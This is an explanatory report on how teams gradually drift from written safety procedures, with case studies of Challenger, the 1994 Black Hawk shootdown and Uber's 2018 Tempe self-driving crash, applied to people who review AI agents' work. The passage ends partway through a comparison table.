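# Gradual drift from written safety procedures in teams that work with AI

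## How written safety rules and daily practice come apart

Practical drift is "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure" (quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an undated overview of the research). The term and definition come from Scott Snook, an organizational theorist who studied a 1994 military accident. Researchers have looked for such drift in spaceflight, the armed forces and industry since the 1980s. It matters for safety because many procedures exist to catch rare errors, so a group that stops following them may notice no difference for years. The same problem now arises when people approve, review or test the work of AI systems.

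In an invented example, an insurance office uses an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) to enter claims into a database. The written procedure requires a clerk to open the original claim form, compare it with the agent's entry and tick a box marked "checked". For the first month the clerks do this and find almost no errors. Then a holiday week leaves a backlog, and one clerk compares only the claims above a certain sum, with no bad results. By the summer most of the clerks read only the agent's own summary before ticking the box, and a new colleague sitting beside them learns to do the same. The original procedure is still in the office manual, and nobody has proposed changing it.

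### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers call the job as the procedure describes it "work as imagined" and the job as people actually do it "work as done". In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Erik Hollnagel (2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. He argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, because every procedure relies on assumptions about the conditions in which people will carry it out. Chip and drug manufacturers can hold those conditions nearly constant, at considerable cost, but most other industries cannot.

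The problem is worse when the people who write a procedure are not the ones who follow it. Someone who plans their own day quickly notices when the plan fails and adjusts it. The people who write procedures usually do so in advance, work elsewhere and hear little about how they turn out. In the insurance office, whoever wrote the checking rule may have pictured a steady flow of claims and an agent that made a mistake every hour or so.

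Procedures are also hard to follow exactly because of the form they take. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) observed that an instruction normally covers one task in isolation, while the worker has several to do at once. Instructions also leave open many choices of method and timing, which the worker has to make on the spot. Rasmussen concluded that people practically never follow rules to the letter. His evidence includes the "work to rule" strike, in which civil servants bring an office to a halt by doing exactly what the regulations require, and studies of nuclear power plants, where operators repeatedly modified their instructions even though the work was highly constrained.

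Following procedures strictly can be dangerous. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, discusses the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after smoke entered the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and suggested dumping fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and delayed the decision about fuel. The fire spread, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker argues that people in such a position can fail either by keeping to the procedure or by departing from it, and that others will blame them in either case. He does not argue that a faster descent would have saved those on board, since the crew could not know how badly damaged the aircraft was or how much time they had.

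A gap between the written procedure and the work is therefore normal, and finding one is little evidence of danger. An explanation of drift has to show why the gap would grow and why that growth would make the work less safe.

### Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen's answer begins with the choice people have in how they do any job. He pictured the possible ways of doing the work as a space with three limits. Crossing the first makes the work so expensive that the organization fails economically. Crossing the second makes the workload more than people will accept. Crossing the third makes the work unsafe, and an error or accident may follow.

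Within the limits set by economic failure, overload and safe performance, people vary how they work from day to day because conditions change and they try things out. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. They would have no overall direction without two steady pressures. Managers push for lower cost, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers find ways of doing the job that take less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move the work toward the limit of safe performance, and Rasmussen thought a systematic migration in that direction was "very likely". Safety campaigns counter this migration, but in his account only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

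Some limits are also easier to see than others. A manager can see costs in the accounts, and a clerk feels a heavy workload by mid-afternoon, but neither has a comparable signal for safety. Dekker similarly observes that organizations easily measure goals such as punctuality and customer satisfaction but have much more trouble measuring how much safety they have given up to reach them.

Rasmussen added a less obvious reason. Engineers give hazardous systems several defences, so that if one fails another will hold. When somebody neglects one defence, nothing visible happens, and how close that person is to an accident depends on whether other people, perhaps in other departments, have neglected theirs. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions at different times about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew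 working patterns. Each was trying to save money or time locally, and none of them could see that their decisions together had reduced the margin of safety. In the insurance office, the clerks might check entries less carefully because an auditor samples them later, while the auditor might take a smaller sample because the clerks have already checked everything.

Rasmussen argued that the last mistake before an accident may be quite ordinary, and that if it had not caused the accident, another mistake probably would have done so later. Because few people follow rules to the letter, an investigator will nearly always find someone who broke one. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much by themselves, because people adapt to a new margin and use it up. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people who work near them.

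The model is qualitative. Rasmussen did not measure the pressures or estimate how fast work moves, and the cases he cites in support, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, are all disasters. The model gives good reason to expect drift where teams are under pressure to cut costs and have overlapping defences, but only evidence about a particular team can show whether it has drifted.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

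The best-documented account of a group coming to accept a growing departure concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported later that year that neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

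On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inch into one of the rings that sealed the booster joints. Engineers blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring. Several flights without damage to these joints followed. In February 1984 a flight came back with erosion on two rings, and Thiokol argued that the shuttle could keep flying. It calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still sealed. Based on that 0.005-inch margin, NASA approved the next flight and accepted in advance that some erosion might occur. From that February flight onward, over half of the missions showed erosion or escaping gas in the main booster joints, compared with one of the first nine. A change to a safety test probably caused the increase. Technicians had raised the air pressure they used to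 check the seals for leaks, and the Commission found support for the view that the higher pressure was making more holes in the putty.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. Her chapter in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how shuttle engineers interpreted the damage they found after each flight. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle and every mission produced some unexpected damage, so damage alone alarmed nobody. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no erosion would follow one with erosion, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Later the signals became routine, and the engineers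 took a repeated pattern of damage as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), Vaughan calls the first decision to accept the damage, in 1981, the critical one, because later analyses built on the analysis behind it.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan rejects a common explanation of the Challenger accident, that managers under schedule pressure knew the risk, broke the rules and gambled. She calls this the "amoral calculator" model. Drawing on interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, she compared the managers' conduct with NASA's written procedures and found that the actions the Commission had treated as violations conformed to the rules. Her evidence also suggests that people misjudged the risk. The night before the launch, Thiokol's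 engineers advised against flying in the cold, and their own managers overruled them. Even so, all but one of those engineers left the discussion expecting more damage to the O-rings but no catastrophe. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had plotted ring damage against temperature for all the launches. Two investigators did so after the accident, and the link with cold was plain. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure still mattered because it shaped what seemed reasonable to engineers and managers before they consciously weighed anything.

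Vaughan argues that structural secrecy kept people outside the group from stepping in. This is her term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on summaries from the engineers responsible for each one, and could challenge only what those engineers presented. On the night before the launch, the participants were in three places, connected by telephone. Thiokol's staff went off the line to confer, and when they returned with a recommendation to fly, the others did not know that the engineers still objected. Nor did the engineers know that people elsewhere had expected a cancellation. The Commission found that those who made the final decision were unaware of the recent history of problems with the O-rings.

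Vaughan's account is persuasive about the managers' sincerity, but some of the record fits it less well. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, called the unchanged joint design "unacceptable" in 1977. He pressed the objection in two memoranda, which were sent under his superior's signature in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to the second. It also concluded that NASA had minimized the joint problems in briefings to management. Vaughan acknowledges that the engineers continued to disagree among themselves. An official assessment can therefore become normal in a group, as it did at NASA, while some members remain worried.

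### Workarounds, shortcuts, ritual checks and open changes

People use "drift" loosely for several kinds of behavior that need different remedies. One is the workaround, an informal way of getting a task done when the official way blocks or slows it. Dekker describes airline mechanics who improvise when the right tool is missing or when they have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with a long list of faults. Hospital staff also improvise, and the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory observes that they often finish necessary tasks despite an obstacle without reporting or fixing it. The patient receives care, but the next shift faces the same obstacle.

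A shortcut saves time or effort when the official way would have worked, as when the clerk compared only the large claims. Shortcuts can be hard to tell from workarounds, because a check that is practical for twenty claims a day may be impossible for two hundred, and colleagues may admire either as a sign of experience. The difference matters because employers will leave bad rules in place if they treat workarounds as laziness, and will lose good ones if they accept every shortcut as necessary.

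In a ritual check, people still perform the visible steps, but the check no longer catches what it was meant to catch. The tick in the insurance office has become a ritual check. Dekker's mechanics are a real example of something close to this. Their supervisors took a signature on a maintenance form to mean that the mechanic had followed the procedure. To the mechanics, it meant that they had got the job done despite missing parts and too little time, and the form looked the same whether or not they had followed the procedure.

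In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why such checks survive. They argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures somewhat separate from the actual work. This ceremonial conformity earns them legitimacy whether or not the work improves. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), by Drew Rae and David Provan, similarly distinguishes safety work, which is what organizations do in the name of safety, such as audits, forms and meetings, from the safety of work, which is how well people are protected from harm. Doing more safety work does not necessarily protect people better. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues extend the worry to AI companies, which they think can complete every safety process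 and still fail.

In an open change, by contrast, someone with the authority to do so alters the rule or grants an exemption, and records the decision. Workers can help bring this about, and a page by the Norwegian industry federation Norsk Industri, *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done” legitimize non-compliance?*, recommends that they do: "follow the rules, and if you can't, then speak up".

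A team can change a rule openly and still make a bad decision. NASA's written requirements called for vital shuttle systems to be able to survive one failure. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the booster joint because tests had shown that the second O-ring might not seal if the first one failed. The joint no longer met the requirement, but in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, a senior NASA official signed a waiver that allowed the shuttle to fly anyway. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was approved so that this launch could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

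### The objection from hindsight

Dekker and Hollnagel warn against reading too much into departures from procedure. Dekker points out that as many of them may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. He cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. That number means little unless we also know how often pilots deviated on flights that landed safely. If crews departed from procedure on eight in ten flights, whether or not the flight crashed, an investigator could learn nothing about the cause from the departures. Investigators rarely have the figure for safe flights, because few people study an ordinary day, and after an accident any departure they find looks like an explanation.

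Hollnagel (2017) goes further, arguing in a set of slides that people's adjustments to circumstances are why work is safe and effective, and also why it sometimes goes wrong. Vaughan's later research supports the first half of that claim. She studied American air traffic control, which mostly succeeds under the same shortage of money that troubled NASA. Controllers routinely improvised to make standard national rules and equipment fit their own airspace. When a new radar facility opened near Boston in 2004 with a control room where they could not hear one another, they helped redesign the room and redivide the airspace. But they did much of this through a joint working group with managers and their union, which makes it closer to an open change than to drift.

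The objection shows that when a team had stopped following a rule before an accident, this does not necessarily mean the departure caused it. It leaves open whether repeated departures can gradually reduce a safety margin that nobody is measuring. Dekker himself, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls the drift into failure a large category of the risk that remains in aerospace, and his 2003 paper describes how each small departure that succeeds can become the new norm, from which people then depart a little further. Hollnagel advises keeping variation within acceptable limits, but a team can do this only if someone knows where the limits are and how close the work has come to them. A long run of safe outcomes does not show this when other defences may have prevented the accidents. Better evidence would be how often people depart from a procedure on days when nothing goes wrong, and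 how many errors the check still catches when they do.

### Four questions for every case

The cases in the sections that follow range from a military operation to a law firm, and people have applied the language of drift to most of them. This report puts four questions of its own to each:

1. Was there a written rule?
2. Did people depart from it repeatedly?
3. Had the departure become ordinary in the group?
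4. Did this happen without a decision to change the rule?

Drift requires a written rule. Work without one may still be dangerous, or it may be very safe. Dekker notes that crews on American aircraft carriers have an excellent record with little of their practice written down. Drift is also a repeated departure from the rule rather than a single lapse. The departure must be ordinary, meaning that colleagues do it in front of one another and newcomers learn it as part of the job, unlike one person's concealed habit. The last question separates drift from an open change to the rule, including a reckless one. None of the four questions is about harm, because a team can drift for years without an accident, and accidents can have other causes.

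The answers can differ, as the Challenger case shows. A written rule required a working backup seal, but the shuttle flew repeatedly without a reliable one, and the people responsible had come to regard this as normal. The case is a strong example of normalization of deviance, but a doubtful example of practical drift because NASA had granted itself a waiver. Even the waiver did not fully settle what people believed about the joint. Long after the joint was reclassified, documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed it as having a backup seal, and the manager who had handled the waiver at the Johnson centre told the Commission that he had assumed there would be a backup most of the time.

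## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and the theory of practical drift

Snook developed the theory of practical drift to explain why two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died. The sky was clear, the pilots were experienced, and the operation had several separate safeguards against mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

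### The shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. Fighters patrolled this no-fly zone. Army helicopters carried people and supplies to a small headquarters at Zakhu, just inside the zone, and sometimes to Kurdish towns farther in. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft, an AWACS, directed the traffic from Turkish airspace. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over 1,000 days without a major accident.

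Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reconstructs the events in *Engineering a Safer World*. The two helicopters reported to the AWACS when they entered the zone, and again when they left Zakhu for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. Flying low through mountain valleys, they disappeared from the radar screens. The controllers assumed the helicopters had landed, so they removed the symbol that marked them.

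Two F-15s had meanwhile entered the zone to check for Iraqi aircraft. The pilots had no reason from their schedule or briefings to expect friendly helicopters, and the AWACS crew reported nothing new when the lead pilot called just before entering. Two minutes into the zone, his radar picked up a low, slow contact. He queried it electronically and got no steady friendly reply. He reported the contact twice. The AWACS crew first said they had nothing on radar there, then said they did, but nobody mentioned the Black Hawks.

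Each pilot then made one fast pass. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds, mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian-built type that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The pilots fired about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

### Written rules and local practice

The operation's rulebook, the Airspace Control Order, barred other aircraft from the zone until fighters had swept it. The helicopters had an official exemption because they flew to Zakhu almost daily, often before the fighters arrived. The exemption was an open change to the rule rather than drift, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots about it. They could still conclude from the written order that no friendly aircraft would be there before them.

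The order also told crews to switch to a separate radio frequency inside the zone. The helicopters stayed on the frequency for aircraft on their way there, so they could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing them. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002), the operation's commander later testified that staff had presented staying on that frequency to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' newer anti-jamming radios. Changing frequency would not have been enough, because the order left the Black Hawks off its list of aircraft types for which F-15 pilots had to turn off the anti-jamming mode. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them and that they urgently needed to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after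 the shootdown.

Each aircraft carried a transponder, which sent a code in response to an electronic query. One of the codes was supposed to change when an aircraft entered the zone, but the helicopters used the outside code everywhere. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that this was routine and that nobody had ever advised them it was wrong. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* attributes the error to staff issuing two versions of the daily orders, with the wrong code in the helicopter unit's version. If so, the helicopter pilots were following their written instructions, and the drift was among the AWACS crews, who saw the wrong code for almost two years and said nothing. According to testimony at a later court-martial, the crews stayed silent because they customarily said as little as possible on the radio and believed that pilots knew what they were doing. Leveson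 finds this unconvincing because the crews had months to raise the matter some other way.

The wrong code may not have contributed to the accident. According to an Air Force analysis that GAO endorsed, the F-15 pilots should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters were using, given the settings the pilots described. A separate, encrypted signal showed the helicopters as friendly for about one second, then failed for reasons nobody has established. Dekker's warning about hindsight applies here because this departure from procedure is easy to document but may have had no effect.

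The daily schedule of flights and their times listed the Black Hawks' times "as required" because the Army's missions changed with each day's needs. The one-page summary that fighter pilots strapped to their knees omitted the helicopters. The Army's daily updates left out complex flight details and came too late for the next day's schedule, and there was no procedure for passing them to the Air Force headquarters. The head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight times because his pilots sometimes flew low. The leader of the F-15 squadron had not, according to Leveson and colleagues, because F-15s did not fly such missions. The rules kept fighters above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400, so the two would not normally meet.

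The AWACS could have made up for all of these gaps, because its crew knew that the helicopters were in the zone. Under the formal procedure, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and passed them to a second controller at the border. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters because most helicopter trips ended just inside the border, and two handovers in a short time seemed a waste of effort. So the controller in charge of the zone never took over the Black Hawks. The commander's representative aboard said afterwards that the AWACS tracked the helicopters "only as a courtesy".

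The helicopter pilots believed that the AWACS was tracking them, and they reported their route using the official code names for towns. The controller who took the call did not know which towns the names meant. At the court-martial, the defence could not find any crew member at the AWACS home base who had ever used the code names. Two instructors were aboard to show the newly arrived crew local practice, but during the flight one took a break in the galley and the other took a nap.

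The missed handover is the clearest case of practical drift in the accident. It was routine, and Leveson thinks it probably developed over time as a more efficient way of working. Even here the written rule is less clear than it seems, because the AWACS crews had no guidance specifically about helicopters inside the zone and had adapted the procedures they used for other aircraft as best they could.

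The F-15 pilots were also required to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the commander's representative on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack, but they did not contact him. A legal adviser to the Air Force investigation told GAO that such reports "may not have been common practice" by then. But a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored this representative's order to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had responded by telling the F-15 detachment that the rule still applied. Breaking a rule that superiors have just restated looks more like defiance or haste than drift. Officials also described poor discipline among the F-15 pilots and a strong rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later and might have made the kill instead. The representative heard the pilots talking to the controllers but did not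 intervene, because he expected them to ask him before they fired.

### Coupling and the four stages

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook tried to explain how such an arrangement could work for three years and then fail within minutes. He described the state of an organization along two dimensions. One is coupling, which is how quickly and directly actions in one part of a system affect the others. Coupling is tight if the effect is immediate and loose if there is slack. The other, which he called the logic of action, is whether people are guided by the rules or by the task in front of them. Together, these dimensions give four stages.

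| Stage | Coupling | People are guided by | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Planners write rules for situations in which every unit depends on the others. |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | Work begins. Units follow the rules but seldom affect one another, so the rules seem excessive. |
| Applied | Loose | Task | Each unit settles into habits that suit its own work. |
| Failed | Tight | Task | Units suddenly depend on one another while each still acts on its own habits. |

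Practical drift is the movement from the engineered stage to the applied stage. Snook regarded the applied stage as stable, because local habits save effort and nothing goes wrong to discourage them. The AWACS crews who stopped handing over helicopters, for example, had less work and no accidents. The system moves to the failed stage when outside circumstances bring the units together.

Drift can stay harmless for a long time and then become dangerous because a written rule governs both how one group works and what other groups expect of it. A group that abandons a rule quickly notices the time saved, but not that other groups still rely on the rule. While coupling is loose, those groups don't notice their reliance either. People also know about the shortcuts in their own unit but tend to assume that other units follow the written rules. Over Iraq, the F-15 pilots assumed that the zone was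 empty because the order specified that it would be. The helicopter pilots assumed that the AWACS was tracking them, and the commander's representative assumed that the fighters would ask before shooting.

On most days these beliefs did not matter, because the fighters stayed high and the helicopters stayed low, usually near the border. On April 14 the helicopters were deep in the zone when the day's first fighters arrived to look for enemies. The helicopters' safety depended on what the F-15 pilots knew, and the groups had no time to discover that they were working from different assumptions.

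In Snook's account, the people in charge usually respond to an accident by writing stricter rules. This returns the organization to the designed stage, and if the new rules are burdensome in ordinary work, the drift begins again. Crews were likely to drift from some of the rules introduced after the shootdown. Helicopter crews had to confirm radio contact with the AWACS at least every 20 minutes while flying, and to climb until they regained contact if they lost it. But they flew low to hide from Iraqi air defences, so a crew that lost contact on a quiet day would have a good reason to stay low. Snook's theory predicts that crews would eventually do so.

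### Leveson's analysis

Leveson treats the same accident as a failure of control. In her model, people at every level of an organization, from pilots to generals, need the means to enforce safety limits on the level below, feedback about whether those limits are holding, and an accurate picture of what is happening. She looks for which of these were missing at each level.

Some of Leveson's findings have little to do with habits. In September 1991 the operation's mission changed, and most of the ground troops left. The officer who had kept the Army and the Air Force in touch with each other also left, and nobody took over the job. Staff began revising the operations plan, but investigators found no evidence that they had finished by 1994. Leveson calls this "asynchronous evolution", meaning that one part of a system changes without the matching changes in other parts. It can happen through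 drift, a reorganization or a new radio.

Leveson and colleagues explain especially well why nobody in command noticed the drift. The operation's commander often flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks, and the AWACS seemed to him to be monitoring them well. He also flew F-16s, saw the helicopters' schedule at the F-16 briefings, and concluded that every squadron received it. In fact, the schedule was there only because of one squadron leader's private initiative. They argue that local fixes like this hid the operation's problems from the people in charge, who had no formal audits to correct the impression.

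Leveson also disputes one of Snook's explanations. When a radar console failed early in the flight, the controller handling the helicopters moved to a seat away from the colleague in charge of the zone. Snook thought this was why the second controller did not learn about the Black Hawks. Leveson replies that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side. The first controller also believed the helicopters were still near the border, so he could not have told his colleague where they were. Her objection is convincing, and it strengthens the case for drift because it attributes the missed handover to an established habit rather than a broken console.

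Snook better explains why capable people came to work this way and why it seemed safe to them for years. Leveson better explains why their superiors did not stop it, and she covers failures that drift cannot account for, such as incompatible radios and identification training that used photographs of helicopters taken from the ground. Her approach also leads more directly to remedies, since an organization could supply each missing link. Its weakness is that it finds something wrong nearly everywhere. One Air Force official counted over 130 mistakes, and a list that long gives little idea of which mattered most.

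### What one accident can prove

Snook built his theory from this accident, so the accident cannot also test it, but it can show that the process he describes is possible. Investigators also collected some evidence about ordinary days, which accident inquiries usually lack. The Black Hawk pilots who described using the wrong code, and the AWACS crew members who had never used the town names, included people who were not flying on April 14. Their accounts suggest that these habits were widespread, which makes it harder to blame only the crews involved. An Air Force task force came close to blaming only those crews in September 1994. It named two breakdowns in crew performance, the poor information from the AWACS and the F-15 pilots' misidentification of the helicopters, and concluded that the accident did not point to a larger problem in the Air Force.

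However, the testimony may be biased, because several witnesses faced charges, and people accused of neglecting a duty have good reason to say that nobody performed it. One accident also cannot show how often drift ends in harm, because nobody has counted the operations that drifted just as far and ended safely.

The theory would be weaker if units that rarely affect one another followed their written rules for years as closely as units that depend on one another every day. It would also be weaker if the gaps behind such accidents usually existed from the start, before anyone had time to drift. Several of the gaps in this case did. Leveson and colleagues found, for example, that nobody had ever established procedures for how AWACS crews should handle helicopters in the zone. Of the failures in the safeguards described above, only the AWACS crews' lapses in tracking the helicopters and their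 silence about the wrong code look much like practical drift. The others resulted from an exemption that one group did not know about, poor planning, or pilots in a hurry.

The move to the failed stage is the hardest part of the theory to test. Leveson and her colleagues wrote in 2002 that the local practice had appeared safe until the helicopters stayed longer and flew farther into the zone than usual. But *Engineering a Safer World* describes such long flights as frequent over the previous three years. If that is right, distance alone did not cause the failure. It had to coincide with other conditions, such as the arrival of the day's first fighters and an AWACS crew on its first day together. The theory can be made to fit every accident if the accident itself is the only evidence that units had become tightly coupled. A fair test would identify beforehand when units will depend on one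 another, then compare what each expects of the others with what they do.

Any team can use the theory to decide where to make that comparison. Danger arises where one group's safety depends on another group following a rule, and the first group cannot see whether the second does. The number of broken rules is a poor guide to this danger. AWACS crews could see the helicopters' wrong code on their screens for almost two years, and the wrong code may have made no difference. But the F-15 pilots could not see that helicopters regularly entered the zone before them, nor could the helicopter pilots see that the AWACS crews had stopped following their route.

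## Uber's test drivers and the 2018 crash in Tempe

Unlike the helicopter pilots over Iraq, Uber could check on the people it relied on. Cameras recorded the operators who supervised its self-driving test cars, but managers seldom watched the recordings. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was responsible for taking over if the car made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

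### The job on paper

While the car drove itself, Uber's procedures required operators to monitor the road and the driving system, take control in an emergency, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet mounted on the dashboard. Uber also banned using a phone while operating a car. This was a "critical" infraction, and the written penalty was dismissal. Operators heard about the ban in their first week of training and could read it in a policy booklet, though they did not sign it separately. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in the Tempe garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait".

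The duties were hard to perform as written. Operators had to hold their hands above the steering wheel, and they could drive for four and a half hours before a mandatory break. Reporting an event on the tablet also meant looking away from the road.

Uber's engineers nevertheless designed the car on the assumption that an operator would be watching. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators met them routinely. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The first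 audible warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. With that system off and Uber's software designed to rely on a human to intervene, preventing the crash depended almost entirely on whether Vasquez was looking at the road.

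### What the cameras recorded

About 15 minutes before she set off, Vasquez took a phone from her backpack and placed it at the bottom of the center console. Records from a streaming service indicate that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down toward the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

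She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no activity at that point. Her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at a staff messaging program on her work phone, which was on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, she was looking away from the road at a work tool.

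Uber told the NTSB that managers randomly checked the in-car video. It could not say how often, because it kept a record only when a check found a violation. It acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

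Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how much video managers watched. It also combines months when each car had two operators with months when it had one, so it doesn't show whether phone use rose when operators began working alone.

### Automation complacency

The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is reduced watchfulness in people who supervise a system that nearly always works. It cited evidence from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. According to the research it summarized, people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails, so an operator may become less reliable as the car improves. The NTSB had already found overreliance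 on automation in two crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018.

Watching a reliable car is difficult because paying attention almost never makes a difference. The car usually does the right thing whether or not the operator is looking at the road, so the operator gets little practice at catching mistakes and no signal that their attention has slipped. In *Death By Uber 3*, Marc Green calls the loss of vigilance inevitable when people passively monitor highly reliable systems, and says that their responses also become slower.

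Uber's operators told Wired that they found it easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him a recording in which he kept typing on his phone after the car had started moving, which he didn't remember doing. He had been honest enough to report himself, so his case suggests that good intentions are a weak protection. In 2013, Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars on condition that they watched the road. Some of them typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

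Vasquez had ridden her route more than 70 times, and on her last trip the car prompted her to take over only once, 19 minutes before the crash. But complacency explains only part of what she did. She had a television show playing before the car reached a public road, which is different from letting her mind wander during a dull task. The NTSB called her longest look away a clear case of deliberate distraction. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, attributed her behavior to the many trips that had gone well. He may be right, but the NTSB measured her gaze on only one trip, so the measurements don't show whether her habit grew gradually or began on her first day alone.

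### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began training in the summer of 2017, Uber's protocol required two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded events on a laptop. That September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

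According to Wired, some employees heard another reason for the staffing change, that Uber wanted to spread its labor costs over more miles. Uber says cost was not a factor. Its managers did want more miles, and former employees recall leaders telling operators to "crush miles". By late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Under Rasmussen's model, such pressure would push the work toward the limit of safe performance, whichever explanation is correct.

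Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his colleagues in training were uneasy about the change from two operators to one. He said companies typically let one person supervise a car only when the software was more mature. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to say that some car operators seemed poorly trained and that cars had suffered damage nearly every other day in February. He urged them to bring back the second operator.

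A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would also have made it awkward to watch television. Caplinger and another operator whom Uber fired for taking a photo both told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague beside them. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Removing the second operator also made the remaining operator's job lonelier and busier.

### Which parts were drift

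Vasquez's phone use, the change to one operator and the lack of supervision give different answers to the four questions used throughout this report.

| Question | Vasquez's phone use | One operator per car | Rare video checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a written rule? | Yes | Yes, requiring two operators | Unclear |
| Did people depart from it repeatedly? | Yes, at least on this trip | No, Uber replaced it | Checks were rare, but no required rate is known |
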